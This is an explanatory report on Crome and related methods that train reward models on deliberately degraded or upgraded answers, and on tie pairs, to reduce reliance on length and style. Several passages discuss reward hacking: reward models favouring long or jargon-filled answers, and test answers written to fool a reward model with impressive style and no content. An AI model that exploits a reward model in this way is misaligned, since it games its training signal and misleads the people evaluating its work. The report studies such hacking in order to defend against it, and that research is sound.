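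In causal inference, a counterfactual concerns one particular case. Many background factors determine an answer, such as the language model's knowledge, its tendencies and the random draws that picked each word. Let u stand for all of these factors and A(u) for the answer they produced. The strict counterfactual is the answer that the same factors would have produced if only the attribute Cⱼ had been set to a different value. Anything that follows from Cⱼ can then change too.

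Suppose a solution says "12 × 15 = 180, so the total is 180." If the same writer had got the multiplication wrong, the solution would have said "12 × 15 = 170, so the total is 170." Changing only the first number is a smaller edit, but it gives "12 × 15 = 170, so the total is 180", which the writer would be unlikely to write. A reward model could reject that version because it contradicts itself, without checking the multiplication. So "everything else stays the same" has to refer only to things that don't follow from the changed attribute.

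Some style attributes follow from content, as the bread example showed for length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore divide style into a part that a careful rewrite can hold fixed and a part that changes with the content. Even a perfect counterfactual would change the second part.

Actual rewrites also make other, unintended changes. Nobody can have a writer produce an answer again with the same background factors, so Crome prompts a language model to change one attribute of the finished answer and preserve the rest. The model has access only to the text and has its own writing tendencies. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models asked for one edit often made others as well, such as making the text more formal or removing HTML tags.

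Traces of the rewriting model's style do the most harm when they always appear in answers with the same label. If a dataset contains only degradation pairs, the rewritten answer is always the worse one, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the rewriting model's prose. Crome also includes upgrade pairs, in which the rewritten answer is the better one. This should make the shortcut less useful, although upgrades may leave different traces than degradations.

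The idea of editing text to change one thing at a time predates reward models for chat assistants. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to turn positive movie reviews negative, and negative ones positive, without making unnecessary changes. For example, an edited review might still describe a horror film but now praise it. The workers made similar edits to sentence pairs for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

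Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the edited ones, and classifiers trained on the edited texts did badly on the originals. Training on both worked well on both. It also made the classifiers less sensitive to irrelevant features such as mentions of genre, because each genre now appeared with both labels. Degradation pairs apply the same principle to comparisons. The label belongs to a pair of answers instead of a single text, and a language model usually does the editing. (Later work found limits to what such edits can teach, which matter for the question of natural errors.)

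### Cases where the line between content and style is unclear

The definition depends on being able to tell content from style. This is easy when the change is a false statement about yeast, but hard for several common kinds of prompt.

Formatting is one of Srivastava and colleagues' standard examples of a style attribute, but their rewriting model listed it as a content attribute for a prompt that requested a table, which fits the second premise. Turning a table into a paragraph therefore gives a degradation pair if the user requested a table, but may give a tie pair otherwise. A reward model can learn this difference only if it takes the prompt into account, and the training data will be correct only if the rewriting model does too.

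Conciseness is harder to classify as either content or style. Srivastava and colleagues treat length as a style attribute, but their rewriting model often lists conciseness as content. For the prompt "At which layer does TCP run in OSI model", a networking question with a one-line answer, Gemma listed accuracy, conciseness, completeness, clarity and context. Making an answer less concise while keeping its information means making it longer, so the difference in length in a conciseness pair is the intended change. Such a pair trains the reward model to score shorter answers higher, while a completeness pair usually does the reverse. If the data contain similar numbers of both, the two effects on length may roughly cancel, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

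The two attributes can also conflict. In one case, the rewriting model listed omitting essential details as a way to increase conciseness. An upgrade that followed this advice would make the answer worse overall, so the label would be wrong.

An attribute that usually makes an answer better can make it worse when the request is harmful. One RewardBench prompt asks how to plan a kidnapping. Crome correctly preferred a one-line refusal, while the two reward models that Srivastava and colleagues compared it with preferred step-by-step instructions. The instructions are worse because they are more complete and more responsive to the question, so a rewrite that made them less complete could be an improvement.

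Refusals are also hard to degrade in a controlled way. Replacing a refusal with compliance changes the answer's length, vocabulary and tone as well as its safety. A subtler rewrite might keep the apology but reveal one useful step, though it would still have to add material. Srivastava and colleagues label their standard instruction for writing degraded answers as intended for non-safety prompts.

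In milder cases, it isn't clear which answer is better. In one example, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbor about a shared fence. RewardBench counts a refusal as the right answer, but Crome and both comparison models preferred a full draft with disclaimers, as many people would. Srivastava and colleagues call this a subjective boundary case. It is an exception to their premise that the relation between content and reward stays the same when the labelers change. A rewrite that turned the draft into a refusal couldn't be labeled in advance, because the label would depend on whose policy the reward model is supposed to learn.

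Degradation pairs are therefore best justified when nobody would dispute whether the attribute matters for the prompt or which direction is better. Correctness nearly always qualifies. Conciseness and format qualify for some prompts, and completeness qualifies when the request is harmless.

### Choosing the label before writing the answer

Other methods also write worse answers on purpose, but often to avoid labeling mistakes. A common way to produce preference data without human labelers is to generate two answers and ask a language model which is better. The model is sometimes wrong, especially when the answers differ in several ways at once.

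In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) choose the preference label before generating the second answer. A language model writes one answer, the developers choose "more preferred" or "less preferred", and the model writes a second answer to fit that label. Its prompt includes the first answer and a guide to what makes an answer good. The model selects a few aspects from the guide and improves or damages the answer on those.

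In one example, the original answer summarizes a Reddit post about a couple whose car broke down. They had called AAA, but a police officer made them use an expensive towing company instead. The degraded summary leaves out AAA and the order to move the car, which lowers its coverage and accuracy.

Shen and colleagues analyze the benefit by asking how often a labeled example appears in synthetic data compared with ideal data. Call this ratio β. It should be close to 1. Suppose answer A is truly better with probability 0.99, and an AI judge reports the wrong winner 10% of the time. For the label "B is better", their formula gives

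β = 0.9 + (0.99 × 0.1) / 0.01 = 10.8

The mistaken label is about eleven times as common as it should be. In RMBoost, mistaken labels are rare because the model wrote the second answer to match the label. The ratio instead depends on how likely the second answer is under the editing instruction, compared with how likely it is as an ordinary answer to the prompt. Both RMBoost and degradation pairs therefore trade some naturalness in the answers for more reliable labels.

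The exchange paid off in Shen and colleagues' experiments. They trained four small reward models on existing preference data with and without synthetic pairs, and tested them on question answering, general chat and Reddit summaries. Adding RMBoost pairs raised accuracy in all twelve combinations. For a reward model built on Google's small Gemini Nano-1, the results were:

| Training data | Question answering | General chat | Summaries |
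|---|---|---|---|
| Existing preference data only | 63.7 | 79.7 | 74.6 |
| With pairs labeled by an AI judge | 61.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| With RMBoost pairs | 68.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 |
| With RMBoost pairs, no named aspects | 63.7 | 88.3 | 75.8 |
| RMBoost pairs only | 61.3 | 74.6 | 71.5 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to degradation pairs. When Shen and colleagues removed the definitions of the aspects and asked simply for a good or bad answer, the gain disappeared on question answering and fell by more than half on summaries, but most of it remained on general chat. Naming what should be worse seems to help, though how much depends on the task. In the last row, the synthetic pairs were less useful than existing preference data when used alone.

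These tests measure accuracy on held-out pairs from the same datasets, where style favors the better answer as it did in training, so they can't show whether the reward model relied less on style.

### What the worse answer keeps from the better one

RMBoost and Crome differ most in how similar the two answers are meant to be. Crome uses a rewrite that is meant to differ in one respect, while in RMBoost, Shen and colleagues let the model change several aspects, partly to make the second answer sufficiently distinct from the first, because they value diversity in the training data.

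The difference shows up in length, as RMBoost's preferred answers on the question-answering data tend to be longer than its rejected ones. Shen and colleagues see it as an advantage that the distribution of length ratios resembles that of real preference data. But this is a drawback for a developer who wants to teach a reward model that length is not quality, because the synthetic pairs repeat the correlation between length and preference found in real pairs.

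Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, change the instruction instead of editing the answer. A language model writes a normal answer to an instruction. It then writes a closely related but not equivalent instruction and answers that as well as it can. They use this second answer as the worse answer to the original instruction. For the bread prompt, the altered instruction could be "Why should bread dough rest before baking?"

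Both answers are then sincere attempts, so neither shows signs of deliberate damage, and a reward model can't tell them apart by the quality of the writing. They differ in relevance to the original instruction, but may also differ in length, structure and vocabulary, since the generating model isn't told to match these. The label can also be wrong if the altered instruction is so close to the original that its answer serves the original just as well.

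Wang, Kulikov and colleagues used these pairs to train a judge that writes out its reasoning. They had the judge evaluate each pair several times, trained it on the reasoning that reached the intended verdict, and repeated the process. Starting from Llama 3 70B, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3% without human preference labels. The gain reflects the repeated self-training as well as the pairs, so it doesn't show how much the altered instructions contributed.

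A cruder version, used in *RRM*, pairs a good answer with an answer to a different prompt. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this trains a reward model to detect whether an answer is on topic, but does little to help it compare two relevant answers that differ in one respect.

In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) build something closer to a degradation pair. They have a language model edit an existing answer to include one of three kinds of error: a mistake of fact or calculation, a flaw in logic, or a hallucination, meaning something made up. They do not tell the model to preserve anything else.

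An example from Rao and colleagues shows how an incomplete edit can create a contradiction. The question is whether exams are the best way to measure a person's knowledge. The original answer says "False" and lists alternatives such as projects and portfolios. The edited answer still says "False", but then calls exams the definitive tool and every other method invalid. Rao and colleagues present this as an error of correctness, but it is also an error of logic, because the explanation now supports the opposite verdict.

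The original answer need not be good. In another example, an answer about ideas in Descartes' time claims that the arrangement of atoms was thought to be the foundation of all knowledge, which is doubtful history. The edited answer replaces the atoms with tiny invisible fairies and calls this "fairy theory". The label is still right, since the edited answer is clearly worse. But a reward model could learn from the pair to reject answers that mention fairies without learning anything about Descartes.

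SeaPO also differs from Crome by directly training the language model that made the edits, without a reward model. The language model learns from the original answers, marked as good, and its own edited answers, marked as bad. The training method, KTO, makes the original answers more likely and the edited ones less likely.

For the Qwen2.5-7B model, the average of seven test scores rose from 64.3 to 70.2. Training in the same way on the bad answers already in the dataset gave an average of 65.7. The largest gains were in truthfulness, where accuracy on one test rose from 42.4% to 60.2%. Results for Llama 3 8B were more mixed. Its accuracy on the same truthfulness test rose from 36.2% to 55.0%, but its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 68.5 to 62.9, and both mathematics scores also fell.

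The side changes may have contributed to such losses. Rao and colleagues observed that outputs with introduced hallucinations were often noticeably shorter, and they suggest that short outputs hurt performance on multi-step problems, though they did not test that explanation separately.

### How bad the fault should be

If a planted fault is too small, the label may be wrong or the reward model may be unable to learn from the pair. A fault that is too large only trains the model to reject nonsense, which most reward models already do.

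Rao and colleagues varied the severity of the errors without specifying their type. Qwen2.5-7B's average score was 66.4 after training on edited answers with minor errors, 67.4 with moderate errors and 68.5 with major errors. Training on answers that were almost entirely wrong gave 64.4, practically the same as no training.

A separate measurement suggests why. Rao and colleagues asked an AI judge to rate 1,000 sampled answers for structure, fluency, relevance, depth and consistency on a scale of 1 to 10, while ignoring factual errors. The bad answers already in the dataset averaged 6.9. Edited answers with one of the three named types of error averaged between 6.7 and 6.9, and those with major errors averaged 6.5. The almost entirely wrong answers averaged only 3.5. Severe damage to the content evidently lowers these other qualities too, which gives a model many possible reasons to reject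 the answer. However, the ratings don't show that each edit preserved its original's style, because they compare the edited answers with other bad answers rather than with their originals.

Targeting specific types of error helped beyond making the errors severe. A mixture of the three named types gave 70.2, against 68.5 for major errors of no particular type. This agrees with the RMBoost result on naming aspects, although each comparison alone is modest evidence. Crome also aims for clear, specific faults, and its checking step rejects a rewrite if the attribute is only subtly weaker.

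Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use deliberately bad answers to find out which faults a reward model misses. Their reward model scores answers to questions about images against a checklist of criteria written for each question. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 answers, 250 for each of four types of failure, and grade each rewrite on every criterion with no, half or full credit. Two other AI judges then checked that the grades fit the answer and that the answer had the intended fault.

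This labeling is more detailed than a preference label. A rewrite may fail one criterion and satisfy the others, and the test shows whether the reward model distinguishes the failed criterion from the satisfied ones. The table shows how often the reward model gave an answer undeserved credit.

| Type of failure | Undeserved credit |
|---|---|
| Fluent but off topic | 1.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% |
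| Relevant analysis without a final answer | 11.5% |
| Written to fool the reward model | 18.0% |

On ordinary answers, the same reward model was right about 95% of the criteria. Off-topic answers were thus the easiest to catch, though relevance was the hardest attribute to isolate in the bread example. Both are probably true because an off-topic answer differs from a good one in many ways, and each difference helps the model detect it.

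Answers written to fool the reward model differ from the worse answer in a degradation pair because the language model made their style more impressive while removing the content. Some replace the answer with technical-sounding jargon. Others assert that a complicated formula simplifies to the right result, or reason soundly and then select the wrong option. Degradation pairs hold style fixed by definition, so they leave answers with more impressive style and worse content out of the training data, even though a language model would tend to produce such answers if it learned to exploit a reward model.

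Yu and colleagues used these rewrites only for testing. Their main result is that, across three training datasets, a vision-language model trained with the checklist rewards averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

The table below sets the methods side by side.

| Method | What the worse answer keeps | How the label is known | Size of the fault | Purpose |
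|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | Everything except one content attribute, as far as the rewriting model manages it | Developers order the damage and a model checks it | One attribute, noticeably worse | Train a reward model |
| RMBoost | The topic and much of the text | Developers choose it before the model writes the answer | A few aspects at once | Train a reward model |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Ordinary writing quality | The answer fits a different instruction | Depends on how close the two instructions are | Train a judge |
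| SeaPO | Whatever the model happens to leave alone | Developers order a type of error | One type of error, clearly present | Train a language model directly |
| Robust rubric rewards | The look of a natural answer | A model grades each criterion and two others check | From plainly off topic to deliberately deceptive | Test a reward model |

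## How Crome targets, writes and filters its degraded answers

Crome starts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 preference pairs on many subjects. For each pair, a language model lists the attributes that matter, makes the better answer worse on each in turn, and makes the worse answer better in the same way. A filter then discards most of the new pairs before training. Srivastava and colleagues print their main prompts and show how one item changes at each rewriting step, so readers can compare the rewrites with the definition of a degradation pair.

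In that item, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The chosen answer introduces the table in a sentence, explains how greenhouse gas emissions and land use changes each warm the planet, and ends by noting that there are many other causes. The rejected answer has the same two rows but explains less and ends by referring to a "Table 1" that does not exist. The chosen answer is 135 words long and the rejected one is 64.

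### Naming the attributes

Crome first gives the rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the prompt and both answers, without indicating which answer was preferred. It asks the model to name five independent attributes that matter for judging an answer to this prompt and to give them weights that add up to 1. For the global-warming prompt, the model named accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).

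The weights do not appear in any of the later prompts or in the training loss, so a pair about conciseness counts as much as a pair about accuracy.

Crome uses a second prompt to get five concrete elements that raise or lower each attribute. For accuracy, the list included correct descriptions of how greenhouse gases trap heat, which raise it, and any suggestion that global warming has a single cause, which lowers it. These elements specify what the rewriting model should change. Without them, an instruction to make an answer "less accurate" could produce anything from a wrong date to complete nonsense.

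The attributes' elements overlap a good deal, although the attributes are supposed to be independent. Explaining how each cause leads to warming is an element of accuracy, completeness and clarity, so a rewrite that deletes the explanations lowers three of the five attributes, whichever one the instruction names. Providing a table counts toward both completeness and format, and the reference to the missing Table 1 counts against both clarity and format.

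Style can also enter at this step. One element listed as improving format is a short introductory sentence acknowledging the question. The chosen answer has such a sentence and the rejected one doesn't. Because the prompt for elements labels the answers as accepted and rejected, the rewriting model may have turned a difference between them into a standard of quality. Elsewhere in the paper, Srivastava and colleagues give "Sure, I can help you with that" as an example of politeness that a reward model might wrongly learn to favor. Crome's developers don't need to list style attributes, but they rely on the rewriting model to keep them off its list of content attributes.

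### Writing and checking the rewrites

The rewriting model degrades the chosen answer five times, once for each attribute, and upgrades the rejected answer five times, so each original pair yields five degradation pairs and five upgrade pairs.

The instruction for a degradation has the model work through these steps:

1. Find which of the listed elements the answer contains, and whether each raises or lowers the attribute.
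2. Distort those elements so that the attribute gets significantly worse, while "strictly preserving" everything else.
3. Compare the result with the original, and degrade it further if the drop is too small.

The model writes out its analysis before it gives the new answer. The instruction for upgrades is nearly identical, except that the model must improve the answer instead of making it worse.

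A language model then uses a separate prompt to pass or fail each rewrite. A degraded answer should pass only if the attribute is noticeably weaker, the change came from distorting the listed elements, and nothing else changed. In the paper's diagram, the same model writes and checks the rewrites, so it may miss its own errors.

The checking prompt is also better suited to confirming the intended damage than to detecting unintended changes. It gives the model the user's prompt, the original answer, the rewrite and the elements of the target attribute, but it doesn't name the other four attributes or mention length, tone or vocabulary. Srivastava and colleagues do not report what share of rewrites fail.

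### Why Crome changes one attribute at a time

In a June 2025 preprint of the paper, Srivastava and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for changing a single content attribute and leaving style alone. The argument assumes that each attribute is either +1 or −1, with k content attributes and ℓ style attributes, where ℓ may be very large. The true reward depends only on the content attributes and on products of two of them, but the reward model may also give weight to style attributes and to products that include them.

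The reward model learns from differences between two answers. In an ordinary pair, many attributes differ at once, so their effects are hard to tell apart. An ideal rewrite changes one content attribute and keeps every style attribute the same, so no style attribute can help predict the winner by itself.

From this, Srivastava and colleagues derive a limit on how far the learned weights can be from the true ones, using a standard method that favors solutions with few nonzero weights. With m rewrites, the limit is proportional to

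4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)

The number of style attributes enters only through a logarithm. With five content attributes, going from 100 style attributes to 10,000 raises log(k + ℓ) from 4.7 to 9.2, so about twice as many rewrites will keep the second term the same. If the true reward depends on few enough attributes and products, the error disappears. This supports the claim that developers don't have to know which style attributes a reward model might exploit.

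However, the argument assumes that no style attribute depends on a content attribute, and more complete answers are often longer. The preprint mentions such side changes when it describes the method, so the theorem covers a simpler case than Crome's actual setting. The ICLR version omits the theorem.

### Five degraded versions of one answer

The table shows how the rewriting model changed the chosen answer about global warming. The word counts and the last column were added for this report.

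| Attribute lowered | What changed | Words | What else the pair could teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | 135 | |
| Accuracy | False or vague explanations replace the original ones, and the two causes become "the same thing" | 123 | Favor technical terms; reject answers that contradict themselves |
| Completeness | Both description cells are empty | 55 | Favor longer answers; reject blank cells |
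| Clarity | The explanations of how each cause leads to warming are gone | 100 | Favor longer or more complete answers |
| Format | The table becomes a paragraph | 132 | Favor tables, whatever the prompt |
| Conciseness | A chatty opening, repetition and extra explanation | 218 | Favor shorter answers; reject a friendly tone |

All five passed verification, although only the format rewrite comes close to changing one thing.

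The accuracy rewrite gives two false mechanisms: greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter, and cleared land causes warming because it is smoother. It also replaces "albedo, water cycling, and energy balance" with "the color of the ground". Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, so the new phrase is more a crude simplification than an error. A reward model could respond to the missing technical terms, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models already score jargon too highly. The rewrite also lists two causes of global warming and then says it has one major cause. Detecting that contradiction takes no knowledge of the climate, so a reward model could reject the rewrite for that reason alone.

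The completeness rewrite keeps the introduction, the names of the causes and the closing note, but leaves the description cells blank. It is 80 words shorter than the original, so a reward model that simply preferred longer answers would rank this pair correctly. The blank cells are also much easier to notice than a missing point in an otherwise full answer.

The clarity rewrite is a milder version of the same thing. It deletes the sentence about gases trapping heat and the example about cleared forests, which makes the answer less complete as well as less clear. It also removes the original's false claim that land reflects less sunlight after people clear a forest. Forests are usually darker than the fields that replace them, so cleared land usually reflects more. The original may still be the better answer on balance, but the pair teaches the reward model to prefer the answer with the false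 statement.

The format rewrite keeps the wording almost exactly, losing only the three words of the table's header. It still begins by announcing a table, which is now untrue. The label is hard to dispute because the user asked for a table. But a reward model would need other prompts to learn whether tables are good in general or good here because the user wanted one.

The conciseness rewrite is 83 words longer than the original. Much of the extra text is repetition, but one added sentence correctly explains that greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation. Another says that sunlight reflected from cleared land causes warming, right after a sentence saying that cleared land reflects less sunlight. So besides making the answer less concise, the rewrite made it more complete and less accurate.

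### Side changes in the upgrades and in the whole dataset

Four of the five upgrades passed. The accuracy, completeness and clarity upgrades added between 26 and 43 words to the rejected answer, mostly to explain how each cause leads to warming. The format upgrade added an introductory sentence before the table and removed the reference to Table 1, but left the rest of the wording unchanged. It therefore trains the reward model, among other things, to prefer answers that open with an introductory sentence.

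The check rejected the conciseness upgrade, which had deleted the table's header row and the reference to Table 1 but shortened nothing else. The paper gives no reason for the rejection, but either the broken table or the trivial cut in length would justify it. The rejected upgrade was the only one in this example that was shorter than the answer it came from.

The better answer is longer in eight of the nine remaining rewritten pairs. The exception is the conciseness degradation, which has 83 extra words. On average, the better answer is 17 words longer, compared with 71 words in the original pair. In this example, rewriting has reduced the link between length and quality but not removed it.

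Srivastava and colleagues plotted the difference in length between the better and the worse answer across the whole dataset. The differences cluster more tightly around zero in the rewritten pairs than in the original ones, and neither the upgrades nor the degradations shift noticeably to one side. This is good evidence that the rewrites don't strengthen a general preference for long answers. But the plot combines all the attributes, so it can't show whether completeness pairs favor long answers and conciseness pairs favor short ones, as they do in the example.

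They also had GPT-4.1 mini rate answers from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user, because they worried that making an answer follow instructions better would also make it more sycophantic. The upgraded answers kept the low sycophancy ratings of the rejected answers they came from. The paper reports no such check for vocabulary, formatting or general tone, which are the most visible incidental changes in the global-warming rewrites.

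### How tie pairs are meant to cancel side changes

Srivastava and colleagues expect rewrites to introduce unintended changes, and their main remedy is to reuse the rewrites in tie pairs. They take two answers to one prompt, attach them to an unrelated prompt, and label them equally good. In one example, two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, an English Renaissance comedy, are attached to a question about RS232 and RS485, which are standards for connecting electronic devices, so neither answer helps the person asking. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues had already labeled two answers borrowed from other prompts as tied. Crome extends this rule to answers that a model has deliberately degraded or upgraded.

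The completeness rewrite shows how this is supposed to work. Let c be the part of the score gap that comes from how well the two answers serve the prompt, and let s be the part that comes from length and other style attributes. Then:

- Under the global-warming prompt, the gap is c + s, and the label pushes it up.
- Under the question about RS232 and RS485, neither answer helps, so c is zero and the gap is s. The label pushes it toward zero.

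If s is the same under both prompts, the reward model can fit both labels only by making c large and s small. The model then has to prefer the full table because the table answers the question, not because it is longer. Nobody has to notice that the rewrite lost 80 words, since the tie pair contains the same two texts and so the same side changes. The method would work equally well on the missing technical terms or the chatty opening, and it requires no new writing.

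The weak point is the assumption that s is the same under both prompts. A reward model could learn to give credit for length only when an answer is on topic. It would then score the two answers equally under the unrelated prompt, as the tie label requires, and still prefer long answers everywhere else. Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing this outcome when they write that if a reward model has learned to favor bullet points, tie labels teach it to reward them "only if the content of the answer is relevant". But in ordinary use nearly all the answers a reward model compares are relevant, so a bias limited to relevant answers would do almost as much harm as a general one.

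A neural network may well learn to drop a bias more easily than to make it depend on relevance. This has to be tested by experiment, and Crome's developers also tried tie pairs that keep the original prompt.

### Which pairs the filter keeps

Before filtering, the dataset is about 21 times its original size. For every original pair there are about ten rewritten pairs and ten tie pairs, or roughly 1.26 million pairs in all. Verification and filtering reduce this to about 3.5 times the original size, or some 210,000 pairs. All the original pairs stay in, so only about one new pair in eight survives. (The preprint describes one tie pair per original pair instead of ten, which would make the unfiltered total 12 times the original. It gives the same final size.)

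The filter relies on a baseline reward model trained only on the original pairs. Let p be the probability it gives to one of the two answers being better. The target is 1 if the label says that answer is better, 0 if it says the answer is worse, and 0.5 for a tie. A pair stays in the training data only if

|p − target| > 0.2

For a degradation pair, the table gives the probability that the original is better.

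| Pair | Baseline's probability | Target | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation pair | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | Dropped |
| Degradation pair | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | Kept |
| Degradation pair | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 | Kept |
| Tie pair | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.10 | Dropped |
| Tie pair | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Kept |

Crome drops a degradation pair if the baseline gives the original a probability of 0.8 or more, which corresponds to a score lead of about 1.4 points. It drops a tie pair if the baseline's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of less than about 0.85 points either way.

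Srivastava and colleagues cite *RRM* for this approach and say that it concentrates training on informative examples. When the model already gets a pair right with a probability of 0.9, the gradient on the score gap is only a quarter as large as for a pair at 0.6, so discarding the easy pairs saves a lot of computing time and loses little training signal.

The filter probably also helps against side changes, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Suppose the baseline has learned to favor long answers. It will rank the completeness pair correctly and with confidence, because the better answer is 80 words longer, so the filter will drop that pair. It may well misrank the conciseness pair, because the better answer is 83 words shorter, and the filter would then keep it. The cues the baseline relies on should therefore point to the wrong answer more often among the surviving pairs than they did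 before filtering. Pairs with misleading cues are the most useful for unlearning a bias. Counts of surviving pairs for each attribute would test this, but the paper doesn't give them.

The same rule also tends to keep mislabeled pairs. If a rewrite is not really worse than its original, a sensible baseline will disagree with the label, and the filter will treat that disagreement as a sign that the pair is informative. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 rewrites have the wrong label, and that the filter keeps 90% of those and 12.5% of the rest. It then keeps 45 wrong labels and about 119 right ones, which raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 27%. This is why the earlier pass-or-fail check matters so much. Srivastava and colleagues mention further quality checks, such as automatic scoring of fluency, but a fluent rewrite can still have the wrong label.

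Filtering could also weaken the tie pairs, because it selects them by the biases the baseline already has, which may not be the ones that Crome's training introduces. The baseline has never trained on rewrites, so it has not been trained to react to the rewriting model's typical phrasing. It will often score an answer and its rewrite about equally under an unrelated prompt, and the filter will then drop the tie pair. A reward model that trains on many thousands of rewrites might start to react to that phrasing, and the tie pairs that could correct this would be gone. Upgrade pairs still give some protection against this.

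### The training loss and its misprinted sign

Crome trains on everything that remains with a single loss made of two sums. Let Δ be the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one, and let d be the difference between the scores of two tied answers. The intended loss is

loss = Σ −log sigmoid(Δ) + λ Σ −½ [log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)]

The first sum is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss over the original, degradation and upgrade pairs. The second sum covers the tie pairs and is weighted by λ, which Srivastava and colleagues set to 1.

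The minus sign that the paper prints in front of λ, in both the main text and the appendix, must be a mistake. The tie loss is always positive and grows as two scores move apart. If training subtracted it, the reward model could lower its total loss without limit by driving the scores of tied answers further apart. The text describes the opposite aim, bringing d close to zero. The preprint contains the same error. Its theoretical appendix gives the total as the preference loss plus λ times the tie loss, but defines the tie loss with an extra minus sign, which reverses it again. The reported gains in robustness would be hard to explain if training had used the printed formula.

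With the sign corrected, the two parts act on a score gap as follows. "Push" means how strongly training tries to change the gap.

| Score gap | Preference loss | Push to widen the gap | Tie loss | Push to narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.48 |

The push from a degradation pair to widen the score gap weakens as the original's lead grows, while the push from a tie pair to close the gap gets stronger. Suppose the reward model scores the full global-warming table 2 points above the one with blank cells, entirely because the full table is longer. The degradation pair then widens the gap with a push of only 0.12. Under the unrelated prompt, the same 2-point lead produces an opposing push of 0.38, so on balance the weight on length should fall. As it falls, the degradation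 pair pushes harder, and the reward model can satisfy it only by responding to what the cells contain.

Because the loss sums over individual pairs, the balance between sensitivity and invariance depends on how many pairs of each kind pass the filter. Srivastava and colleagues report only the combined total. If most of the remaining pairs were tie pairs, λ = 1 would put much more emphasis on invariance than one would expect from the formula.

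The same loss works for both designs of reward model. In the version that scores each answer separately, the gaps are differences between scores. In the pairwise version, the gap is the log-odds of the output "A" against "B". Training is one pass through the data, in batches of 256 pairs.

### What the rewriting costs

Srivastava and colleagues estimate that training a 9-billion-parameter reward model takes 15 hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, which costs $300 at $20 an hour. They estimate that rewriting 600,000 answers costs about $120 at $0.40 per million output tokens, which implies an average of 500 tokens per answer. Rewriting therefore adds about 40% to the cost of training.

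The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate appears to cover only the rewrites. Judging by the printed prompts, each original pair needs one request to name the attributes, five to list their elements, ten to write the new answers and ten to check them. That makes 26 requests per pair and nearly 1.6 million in total, and the estimate doesn't count the text sent to the model with each request. Filtering adds the cost of training the baseline reward model and running it on about 1.2 million new pairs. Even so, the language model requests would probably cost only hundreds of dollars at the prices Srivastava and colleagues quote.

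## What the Crome experiments found

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with two baselines that start from the same UltraFeedback pairs. One is a plain reward model trained only on those pairs. The other is RRM, whose training set is about as large as Crome's but contains no newly written text. The researchers built reward models from Google's Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and tried each in both designs, pairwise and separate scoring (labeled Bradley-Terry below).

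The main results for Gemma-2-9B are means of three training runs, while those for the other two models come from one run each. The 2025 preprint by Srivastava and colleagues reports slightly larger gains over RRM on RewardBench than the ICLR version does: 5.4 points on average (5.3 in the ICLR version), 13.2 on Safety (12.4) and 7.2 on Reasoning (7.1). The preprint's figures match a single run that the ICLR version also reports.

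All of these results are for the full method, so they can't show how much the degradation pairs contributed.

### RewardBench

The table shows the percentage of RewardBench pairs that each reward model built on Gemma-2-9B ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, plain | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
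| Pairwise, Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Bradley-Terry, RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley-Terry, Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

In the pairwise design, more than nine tenths of Crome's lead over RRM comes from Safety and Reasoning. Crome's gain over the plain reward model comes almost evenly from Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning, at 8 to 10 points each. RRM achieves most of the Chat-Hard gain without any rewriting.

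Part of Crome's Safety lead over RRM comes from RRM scoring 2.8 points below the plain model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, found a larger drop when they reran RRM on other data. Safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0% with Gemma-2-9B and from 83.2% to 68.9% with Gemma-2-2B. RRM may lose accuracy because its training favors answers that stay on topic, and a refusal can look off topic beside a harmful answer that responds directly. Lu and colleagues describe this problem in their own method. However, RRM raised Safety by 4 points in the Bradley-Terry runs with Crome's data. Crome beat the plain model on Safety by 10 points in one design and 15 in the other, so its gain doesn't depend on RRM being weak.

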